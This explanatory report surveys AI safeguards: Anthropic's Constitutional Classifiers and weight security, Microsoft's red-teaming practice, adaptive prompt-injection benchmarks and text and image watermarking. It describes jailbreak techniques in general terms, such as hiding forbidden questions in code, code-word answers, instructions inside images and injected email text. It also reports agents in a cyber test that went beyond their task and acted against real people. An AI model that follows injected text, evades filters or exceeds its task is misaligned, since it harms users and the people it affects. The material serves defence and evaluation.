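Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 reached this threshold, but it could no longer rule it out. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than the company's previous model on some tests related to these weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic also expected later models to need the protections, so it wanted to practise using them and find the faults early.

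The expected-loss formula is little help here because nobody has good statistics on how often people would use AI to try to build such a weapon or how often they would succeed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) therefore takes a qualitative approach, which is to identify the most likely routes to a catastrophe and put significant obstacles in the way. Anthropic rejected a stricter reading of its policy that would have required it to block every route, because the drawbacks would be out of proportion to the benefits. That seems sensible, but the qualitative approach gives outsiders no number to check.

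### Why the filters cover so little

At first the new filters covered only biological weapons. They were not designed to stop fraud or malware, or to hide individual facts about weapons that anyone can look up.

Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts, who stressed that making such a weapon is a long process with many points of failure. The company concluded that a novice would need dozens of detailed answers over weeks or months. A trick that extracts one answer would not be enough, so the filters mainly target universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject.

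Keeping the filters narrow also limits harm to legitimate work. A filter that blocked everything about viruses would hinder far more vaccine researchers than terrorists. Even narrow filters can obstruct some research, so Anthropic exempts certain organisations after checking that they are legitimate and have basic security.

Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little help, or who tries to build a weapon by a route the company did not focus on.

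### How written rules become a filter

The filters are called Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic makes them:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with scaling up the production of restricted chemicals.
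2. A language model that has not learned to refuse harmful requests writes many questions and answers for each category.
3. Software adds variety by translating and rephrasing these examples and disguising them with known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. Anthropic trains further language models on the labelled examples. One checks the user's input. Another scores the answer as the main model writes it, and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

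If a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks. The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of forbidden content, because it trains the filter not to block harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### What the filters stopped and what they cost

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor. Both papers come from Anthropic.

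| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Under 5%, compared with 86% without filters | No comparable rate; one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts |
| Extra refusals | 0.38% of ordinary traffic | 0.05% of ordinary traffic |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | 3.5% of what the previous generation of filters needed |
| Outside testing | Over 3,000 hours | About 1,736 hours |

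If a service received a million requests a day and nearly all were harmless, the fall in refusals would reduce wrongly blocked requests from about 3,800 a day to 500. The extra computing may now be less than 1% of what it takes to run the model, assuming that the previous generation still needed about 23.7%.

The first column combines results from two systems. Human red teamers spent the 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests. The other figures come from a more practical version, which Sharma and colleagues tested with automated attacks. People might have found weaknesses that the automated tests missed.

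Testing the prototype was still worthwhile. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One person seemed to succeed, but had found a programming error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it.

For the successor, a jailbreak counts as serious if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation and one in 198,000 against the successor. This is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because if the successor were no better, testers would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and would still have found one or none about one time in nine.

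The new design also doesn't explain most of the fall in refusals, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic. The reduction in computing is more clearly due to the new design.

A public challenge gives a better idea of how much work it takes to beat the filters. Of the 339 people who got past an earlier set of filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. That would deter most people, though a skilled and determined attacker could spare the time. Anthropic's deployed filters were smaller and less strict than those in the challenge, so they may have been easier to beat. The company also offered up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, giving skilled people a reason to report one instead of selling it.

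### How the successor became cheaper

The older filters checked the question and the answer separately. Attackers got around this by scattering a forbidden question through harmless-looking computer code, or by having the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the question. The newer filter checks the question and answer together. This makes it harder for attackers to find a disguise that works, but the first version used about 50% more computing power than the older filters.

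Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed for filtering by running a linear probe first. The probe takes the internal numbers the main model computes while writing an answer, multiplies them by learned weights, and adds up the results to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. This takes almost no extra computation because the main model has already produced the numbers. The system sends only suspicious exchanges to a second filter, a separate language model, and combines the two scores to decide whether to block them.

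The average cost of checking an exchange is:

```
cost = first check + (share sent on × second check)
```

Suppose the second filter uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In an intermediate design, the first check was a smaller language model that used about a third of a unit and sent about 10% of exchanges to the second filter, for a total of about 0.43 units (0.33 + 0.10). The probe uses almost no compute and sends on about 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

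The first check can be overcautious, since a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The probe also makes somewhat different mistakes from the language model, so the two together catch more attacks than either alone. A company that rents its model usually can't build a probe, because it can't see the model's internal numbers, but it could put a small filter in front of a larger one.

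An attacker who gets past the filters may still get less accurate answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises of this kind on difficult science questions, and Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. They worry that attackers will find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Why the weights needed separate protection

Filters protect only the service that Anthropic runs. Someone who stole the weights could run the model on other computers, without filters or logs, and Anthropic would have no account to close. ASL-3 therefore has a separate security standard, and Anthropic added more than 100 controls to meet it. About 5.2% of the company's staff worked on security or related jobs at the time.

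One control requires a second person to approve an employee's access to the weights. The employee must also use a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. Stealing one employee's login would not be enough to get in, whereas the thieves in the Drift case needed only the stolen tokens.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the weights are so large. For example, a hypothetical one-terabyte file would take about 17 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte per second, giving the security team time to notice. The same limit would do little to protect something as small as a password. In 2025, Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

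Other controls are more ordinary. Staff laptops run only approved software, important code changes need extra review, and decoys help to reveal intruders.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker each could withstand, since a list of controls doesn't show whom they would stop. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, summarises three of the levels. Level 1 can stop amateurs, Level 3 can stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 is for a developer that is a priority target for a state's hackers.

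The report covers 38 kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion and armed break-ins among these attacks, and argues that market forces alone won't make AI companies secure enough.

ASL-3 is meant to stop roughly the attackers in level 3, including organised criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic made that exclusion explicit on 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing that it was applying the standard. The two-person rule should still hinder such an insider, but the company did not claim to be secure against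 one.

Guarding the weights doesn't protect the ideas behind a model either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can reveal a training technique in a short conversation. Limits on outgoing data can't prevent that.

### Objections and replies

Many serious harms fall outside such narrow filters. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and cyberattacks as well as biological misuse. Anthropic can reply that it has other defences against these harms, such as training and account bans. It can also reply that broad filters hurt legitimate users, as Hugging Face's staff found when they investigated the July breach.

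The evidence also comes mostly from Anthropic. UK and US government testers and researchers from FAR.AI have attacked versions of the filters, but the published figures are the company's own. Its paid testing can also miss jailbreaks. Nobody in the bounty programme found one that got the intermediate design to answer all eight questions, but experts using automated tools outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks.

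A larger failure occurred because the filters were switched off, not because they were weak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that its biological filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and the outside vendors who vetted them often did so poorly. One mistake in an internal setting had turned off two layers of defence, the blocking and the logging.

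Anthropic later used a model to search the 133 million exchanges, and staff read the 62 most worrying ones that did not come from its own teams or deliberate testing. They found no clear misuse. But Anthropic's tests of its filters could not have revealed that the filters were off, and it now considers it more likely that other such gaps exist. The best defence of its approach is that it found and published the problem. It also lowered the safety rating it had given itself in February.

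The third objection is that filters on Claude help only while models with public weights are less useful than Claude for building weapons. Nobody can force people who download a model to run a filter, and the developer can't take the weights back. Anthropic concedes in its policy that a model with public weights might never pass the policy's tests, because users could probably remove the safeguards with further training. Anthropic can fairly answer that its filters still delay misuse, and that it can only control its own models.

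### What changed in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, but it rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum. It considers RAND's level 4 roughly right for more dangerous models, but includes it only as a recommendation for the industry.

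The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that it still relies largely on self-reporting. GovAI worries that other companies will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep.

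Anthropic introduced filters for dangerous cybersecurity work with Claude Fable 5. In October it gave more vetted security professionals access to its strongest models with fewer safeguards, as Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports. Large customers often don't want a vendor to keep their data, but misuse is harder to spot without it. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that monitors for misuse automatically without retaining the data.

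In October 2026 Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the people in its bounty programme, using eight questions and three generations of biological filters. The automated attacker beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. Anthropic can now find weaknesses much faster, but so could an attacker with a similar tool. The 50 hours from the earlier challenge is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed today.

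Weight security may be further behind. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached another threshold in its policy, at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on the models and progress it expects, and does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has reached the threshold. For this threshold, the policy recommends that the whole industry have security close to RAND's level 4. Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated networks, but its target date for a broad set of security improvements is July 2027.

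Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause and wrote that the company had started working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could make Anthropic's claims easier to trust. The pause does less to protect the weights, because a thief can also steal an unreleased model.

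## Testing by attack: Microsoft's AI red team

Anthropic learned what its filters missed largely by paying people to attack them. Microsoft has had a permanent team doing this for its own AI products since 2018, when the work mostly concerned ordinary software flaws and older kinds of machine learning. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works and what it learned from more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024.

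SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for AI assistants. About three-quarters therefore combined a model with other software. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a team that attacks only the model can miss flaws in the databases, filters and cloud services around it, and may find problems that don't occur in the finished product.

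### How an exercise runs

The team first chooses a system and a possible harm, then works backwards to the ways someone could cause that harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this produces more useful results than starting with a favourite attack. The same model poses much more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction. The model's abilities also affect which attacks are worth testing. For example, testing a small model with coded instructions is a waste of time if it can't decode them.

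Next, the testers write down who the attacker is, what methods they would use, which weakness makes the attack possible and what damage would follow. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker is a scammer, the method is an indirect prompt injection in an email, the weakness is the AI assistant's tendency to follow the injected instructions, and the damage comes when the user clicks a malicious link in the assistant's summary.

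The team also imitates users who aren't hostile. It has played users in distress to see how a chatbot responds to someone who mentions self-harm. To look for gender bias, it sent each of its prompts to an image generator 50 times and recorded whether the people in the pictures were men or women.

The testers then probe the system by hand. Simple tricks often work as well as attacks that need advanced mathematics and full access to the model, and real attackers tend to prefer the simple tricks. To test more widely, the team uses PyRIT, Microsoft's free toolkit. PyRIT supplies prompts, rewrites them in different forms, runs automated attacks and scores the answers. A model may respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so repeating an attack shows how often it works.

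PyRIT can use a language model to judge answers, which works well for obvious hate speech but less well for medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. The team has brought in specialists to assess answers that neither its own staff nor a model could judge.

Finally, the red team reports the problems it found, the product's developers fix them, and the red team attacks again. Microsoft (2025) describes red teaming as a first step, followed by work to measure and manage the risks.

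### An old flaw and a new one

One operation examined an AI service that processed videos using an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the service to send requests to internal systems the attacker could not reach directly. This attack, called server-side request forgery, did not involve the AI model and was a familiar problem long before chatbots.

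The developers updated FFmpeg, which closed the known flaw. They also moved it into an isolated environment with no network access, which should limit the damage from any similar undiscovered flaw.

In another operation, the team tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when the team put the instructions in an image. Its safety training had evidently worked better for typed text than for text in images. Testing only typed prompts would have made the model look much safer than it was.

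The second flaw is harder to fix. Developers can usually reproduce an ordinary software flaw, explain it and check that an update has removed it. When a prompt gets a harmful answer from a model, they may not know why the prompt worked, how often it will work again or which other prompts would do the same. More training may stop the model from producing the images in the report but not others.

Neither discovery protected anyone by itself. The video service remained as exposed as before the exercise until the developers updated FFmpeg. Similarly, in June 2026, OpenAI's staff had an alert about the agents in ExploitGym but let the test continue.

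### Making an attack cost more than it gains

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect red teaming to make any system unbreakable. They cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance at all of producing a particular answer, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. They argue that defenders should instead try to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. In simple terms, an attack is worth attempting if:

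chance of success × gain > cost of the attack

Suppose a criminal could gain $5,000 by redirecting a supplier's payment, and expects one attempt in ten to work. An attempt is worth $500 on average, so it is profitable if it costs $50 to prepare. It becomes unprofitable if the defender raises the cost to $2,000, or cuts the chance of success to one in a thousand, which reduces the attempt's average value to $5.

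Microsoft tries to make AI systems harder to attack by using "break-fix cycles". Testers attack a system, developers repair it, and the testers attack again until a wide range of attacks fail. Microsoft used this method on Phi-3, a family of language models. Each round should remove some of the easiest remaining attacks. Repairs can also create new weaknesses, so the next round has to cover more than the attacks found in the last one.

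Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, suggest that the effort needed to jailbreak an AI system can rise quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for each that would work on requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system, using a method that was already public. The later one took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

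At an assumed $200 an hour, the labour cost rose from about $33 to $1,400. That is still little money for a serious criminal, though AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

One weakness of the economic argument is that an attacker who finds a method can reuse it or post it online. If an email costs $2,000 to prepare but works against 1,000 companies, it costs only $2 per company. A developer therefore has to fix flaws quickly as well as make them hard to find. The argument also applies poorly to attackers who aren't after money, such as someone who wants to build a biological weapon.

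The cost of an attack can fall again as attackers get better tools. AISI's report found that models in 2025 still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December 2026, two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest cyber range (a practice network for hacking) AISI has built. Hacking a network is different from jailbreaking a model, but 2025 estimates of what either costs an attacker are probably out of date.

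### People, programs, competitions and bounties

Manual red teaming can cover the whole system. In one operation, Microsoft's testers combined weaknesses in a model and the code around it to extract users' private data. A program that only sent prompts to the model would probably have missed this attack. But skilled testers are scarce, another team might find different flaws, and some of the work exposes people to disturbing material.

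Testers also can't infer much from one exercise about harms it didn't cover. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker reports that testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Developers had put much more work into guarding against biological misuse.

Automated testing can cover far more attempts than manual testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised AI chips to search for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $700,000 to $1.4 million. OpenAI also continues its automated attacks after release.

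Less ambitious automated tests are much cheaper, and they allow a fair comparison between vendors. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

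- For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every subject.
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.
- FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI warns against treating the last result as proof of safety. The figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models a skilled attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

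GPT-5.6 shows why the warning matters. The security company Penligent reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the model's release, some within hours. OpenAI then dealt with the specific attacks, so FAR.AI may have tested a better-defended system. But AISI expected further red teaming to uncover similar methods.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argued in 2025 that people must stay closely involved in red teaming. Their argument is now weaker for the task of finding wording that gets past a safeguard, because Anthropic's automated attacker has matched or beaten the best human result in all 24 of the company's comparisons. People still have to decide which harms matter and whether a test resembles real use.

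Automated attackers can also cause harm themselves. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents in a cybersecurity test went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It was ready to resume most of its testing by October. A company that runs attacking agents also has to pay to contain them.

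Public competitions bring in more kinds of attacker. Nasr and colleagues held one online with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none. But an organiser can't easily bring the same people back to test a fix.

One way around this is to have people submit programs. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a competition in March and April 2026 that received 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones. The organisers ran 18,422 contests in the final scoring rounds. All the programs used the same language model, but the attack success rate differed by 26.5 percentage points between defending programs, so the software around a model can greatly affect how often attacks succeed.

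A bounty pays mainly for success, so it costs little if nobody succeeds. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five forbidden questions about biology. The offer covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, not the ChatGPT website. If nobody claims such a prize, the system may be strong, or the best attackers may have been working on something else.

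| Method | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise by hand | Skilled staff; 10 minutes to over seven hours per universal jailbreak in AISI's two tests | The whole system, but few harms at a time | Low, because results depend on the testers |
| Automated testing | From cheap tests of known methods to 700,000 hours of computing | Many attempts, mostly on the model and its safeguards | High, if the model and settings stay the same |
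| Public competition | Organisation, prizes and computing | Many people's ideas on a few set tasks | Low with people, high with submitted programs |
| Bounty | Mostly prizes, such as OpenAI's $25,000 | Only the product and questions in the rules | Low, because different people may take part |

A company with one email assistant could sensibly test it briefly by hand to find out what could go wrong, then run automated tests whenever the assistant changes. Competitions and large bounties make more sense for developers whose models serve millions of people.

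### Why fixed tests mislead

The easiest test to repeat is a fixed list of known attacks. It is useful for checking that an old flaw hasn't returned, but developers soon do so well on it that they learn little from it. For example, in OpenAI's test of known prompt injections through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 out of 1, and both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000. In a test with stronger attacks on search and other tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910.

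Jain and colleagues measured what happens when the attacker can learn. Their benchmark, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, has 21 scenarios. In each, one model does a job such as sorting support tickets, and an attacking model controls part of the text that the first model reads. The attacker sees the response and can revise its text for up to 15 rounds, while the defending model starts afresh each time. Three models took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests.

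| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising when the contests stopped, so even these figures don't show how often an attacker could succeed with more rounds.

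Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and none when it couldn't. A test that uses a fixed list of attacks leaves out this learning, however long the list is.

Attacks found on one model are also a poor test of another. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of attacks, the sequences worked again 67% of the time against the same model, but only 12% of the time against the other two. A vendor could therefore get a good score by testing its model with attacks developed against a competitor's. An attack that works on one customer also has a good chance of working on others who use the same model.

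The averages don't show how much results differed between tasks. Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, but it gave away a secret password in 30 of 60 contests, compared with six for GPT-5.4 and three for Gemini. Gemini was much worse at a task in which the attacker forged a reviewer's score for a research paper. A company that chose Opus for its average would have picked the weakest of the three at protecting a password.

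Repairs can be just as uneven. The researchers added one paragraph telling the models to trust their main task over later text that contradicted it. This reduced successful attacks with the forged score from 13 in 45 to none, but the password leaked in 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change. Retesting only the forged score would have made the repair look complete.

The tasks were simulated, the models had no working tools, and most pairings had only five trials per scenario. All three models are also out of date, so the difference between one round and 15 is more informative than the exact rates.

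A result with no failures is especially hard to interpret when the sample is small. GPT-5.4 resisted the forged score in all of its first 15 contests, then failed once in 60 more. More tests reduce this uncertainty, but only for the kinds of attack that testers tried.

The same problem affects products built to stop attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences, and their adaptive attacks got past most of them over 90% of the time. Against two of the defences, known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

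Microsoft's experience shows the risk of reading too much into a clean red-team report. The company had had an AI red team for years when outside researchers found the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot in 2025 and three more ways to leak data in 2026. Its testers may never have examined those features, or they may have examined them and missed the flaws. Customers could not have told which had happened from a statement that the company had red teamed its products.

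### What a buyer should ask a vendor

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that people used the term for very different activities. They argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", and wrote a bank of questions to help people plan and judge exercises. A company buying an AI assistant could start with these:

- What exactly did you test? A result for the model alone may not apply to the finished product, and a result for an older version may not apply to the current one.
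- Which harms did you look for? Strong protection against questions about biological weapons doesn't show that the assistant will keep a customer's files private.
- Who attacked it, and could they adapt? The vendor should give the number of attempts, the time the testers had and what counted as a success.
- What did they find, and what have you fixed? A long list of repaired flaws can be a better sign than an empty report.
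- Did somebody attack the repaired version? The testers should have tried new attacks as well as the ones in the original report.
- How many ordinary requests does the product now refuse? A repair that blocks half of an employee's work may not be worth having.
- What leads to another test? A new model, tool or data source should be enough.

AISI's results support Google's finding that a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to attack. AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on difficult science questions and their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It concluded that protection depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into it.

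Independent results are useful because vendors choose which of their own results to publish. FAR.AI suggests that governments could buy only models that meet a minimum standard. Private companies could do the same. A buyer learns more when a model fails this standard than when it passes, because FAR.AI built the standard from defences that other developers already use.

A small customer may not get detailed answers, and a vendor has good reason to keep working attacks secret. But the vendor can say, without helping attackers much, how many serious flaws its testers found, how many remain open and when it last tested the repairs. A buyer who is told that the testers found nothing should ask how long they looked.

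## Marking what a model produces: OpenAI's changing decisions on watermarks

Red teaming, filters and access rules apply while someone is using an AI system. A content watermark helps a reader check later whether an AI system made a text or image. OpenAI had a text watermark ready by about 2023 but held it back, and announced only in October 2026 that it would mark ChatGPT's text. Most of its reasons for waiting still apply, so they are a good guide to what a watermark can do.

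### How a text watermark works

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one at random, so that likelier words come up more often. (Strictly, it picks tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word.) A watermark makes the choice slightly less random. Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, explains the best-known method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. In its simplest form it works like this:

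1. Software combines the previous word with a secret key to produce a number that looks random.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary in half and favours one of the halves.
3. It raises the probability of the favoured words a little, and the model picks a word as usual.
4. For the next word, it starts again and gets a different split.

Readers don't notice because the favoured half keeps changing. The software might favour "warm" after "is" but not after "was". Anyone with the key can rebuild the splits and count the favoured words in a text, even without access to the model. In human writing, about half the words should be favoured ones by chance.

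Suppose a text of 200 words contains 130 favoured words, where chance predicts 100. The detector compares the surplus of 30 with the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies by luck:

```
z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × ½ × ½) = 30 / √50 ≈ 4.24
```

A detector that flagged every text with a z of 4.24 or more would wrongly flag about one human text in 90,000. The calculation treats each word as a separate coin toss, so it can be wrong for a text that repeats phrases, because each repetition gives the same result.

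Short texts are much harder to mark. To reach the same z, a 50-word text would need 40 favoured words (80%), while an 800-word text would need only 460 (57.5%).

Predictable texts are hard to mark too. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a request for Shakespeare's most famous line. The best answer is "To be, or not to be", and a model that swapped in favoured words would get it wrong. Computer code, mathematics and lists of names also leave little choice of words.

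### Google's SynthID for text

Google announced in May 2024 that SynthID, its family of watermarks, could mark text as well as images. It put the text version into Gemini that year.

SynthID holds a small tournament for each word instead of favouring half the vocabulary. Suppose Gemini is finishing the sentence "The weather today is". It draws several candidates from its usual probabilities, perhaps "warm", "cold", "warm" and "mild". A secret scoring function, which depends on the key and the preceding words, gives each candidate a score. The candidates compete in pairs and the higher score wins. The winners then meet under a second scoring function, and so on, for 30 layers by default. Over a long passage, the winning words have an unusually high average score, which the detector measures. The tournament has no effect when every candidate is the same word.

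Google tested its watermark's effect on quality with about 20 million live Gemini responses. According to Hamamoto, the share that users gave a thumbs-up changed by 0.01%, and responses took 0.57% longer. This is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark, but weaker evidence about rarer problems, because a thumbs-up is a crude measure and an average can hide damage to a few kinds of task. Hale (2026), in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, reports research suggesting that a watermark can change how a model follows its safety rules. Thumbs-up counts probably wouldn't reveal that, so a developer that adds a watermark should repeat its safety tests with the watermark on.

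### Marks on images, and signed metadata

Images have far more room for a hidden signal than text does. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains over three million numbers, and software can change many of them slightly without any visible effect. A 200-word email offers at most 200 word choices, all visible to the reader. SynthID for images puts its signal into the pixels, and Google intends it to survive screenshots, resizing and compression.

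Provenance metadata is signed information about how a file was made, attached to the file itself. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. An image generator can attach to each picture a record of which tool made it and when. The generator also computes a short fingerprint of the picture and signs the record and fingerprint together with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the picture without adding a new signed entry, the fingerprint no longer matches.

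The signature makes the record hard to forge, but the record can still be separated from the image. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and some websites remove metadata when people upload images.

| | Text watermark | SynthID on images | C2PA metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the signal is | In the choice of words | In the pixels | In a record attached to the file |
| What it can show | That a certain developer's model probably processed the text | That a supported tool probably made the image | The tool, the date and sometimes later edits |
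| What can remove it | Rewriting or translation | Heavy editing, cropping or added noise | A screenshot, a file conversion or an upload |

A developer gains by using both image methods because they fail in different ways. If a website strips the metadata, the watermark may still be there.

### Why OpenAI held its text watermark back

On 4 August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a reliable way to detect essays written with ChatGPT and had argued internally for about two years over whether to release it. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes one of the newspaper's sources as saying that release was "just a matter of pressing a button".

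The Journal's article also described two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. In one, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such a tool to cause false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, concluded that a watermark would be ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, since a determined cheat could use another company's model.

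The 30% figure describes what people said they would do if ChatGPT alone had a watermark, not if every major chatbot had one. It was therefore a better argument for waiting until rivals added watermarks too than for never marking text.

OpenAI gave two other reasons on the day of the article. The first was that the watermark was too easy to remove. OpenAI said the method was highly accurate and withstood paraphrasing of parts of a text, but was weaker against translation, rewording by another model and a simple formatting trick. The second was that watermarking could stigmatise people who use AI, especially those who use it to help them write in a second language.

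The second reason can apply even more strongly to the alternatives to watermarks. Some detectors guess from a text's style instead of looking for a watermark, and Hamamoto notes their well-documented bias against non-native writers of English. A watermark detector doesn't judge style, so it should be no more likely to accuse a non-native speaker who hasn't used AI than a native speaker who hasn't. But someone who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in their own email may end up with marked text, and non-native speakers presumably do this more often.

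Meanwhile, OpenAI marked other kinds of content. It had been adding C2PA metadata to generated images since 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google's SynthID watermark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* reports that this was the first time a major rival of Google had used the watermark. OpenAI also opened a website where anyone could upload an image and check it. By August it was putting SynthID into audio as well.

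### What changed in 2026

That August, OpenAI said on its help page that it aimed to extend these signals to text, and cited its commitments under the European Union's voluntary code on AI-generated content. The EU's AI Act had just begun to require developers to mark what their models generate.

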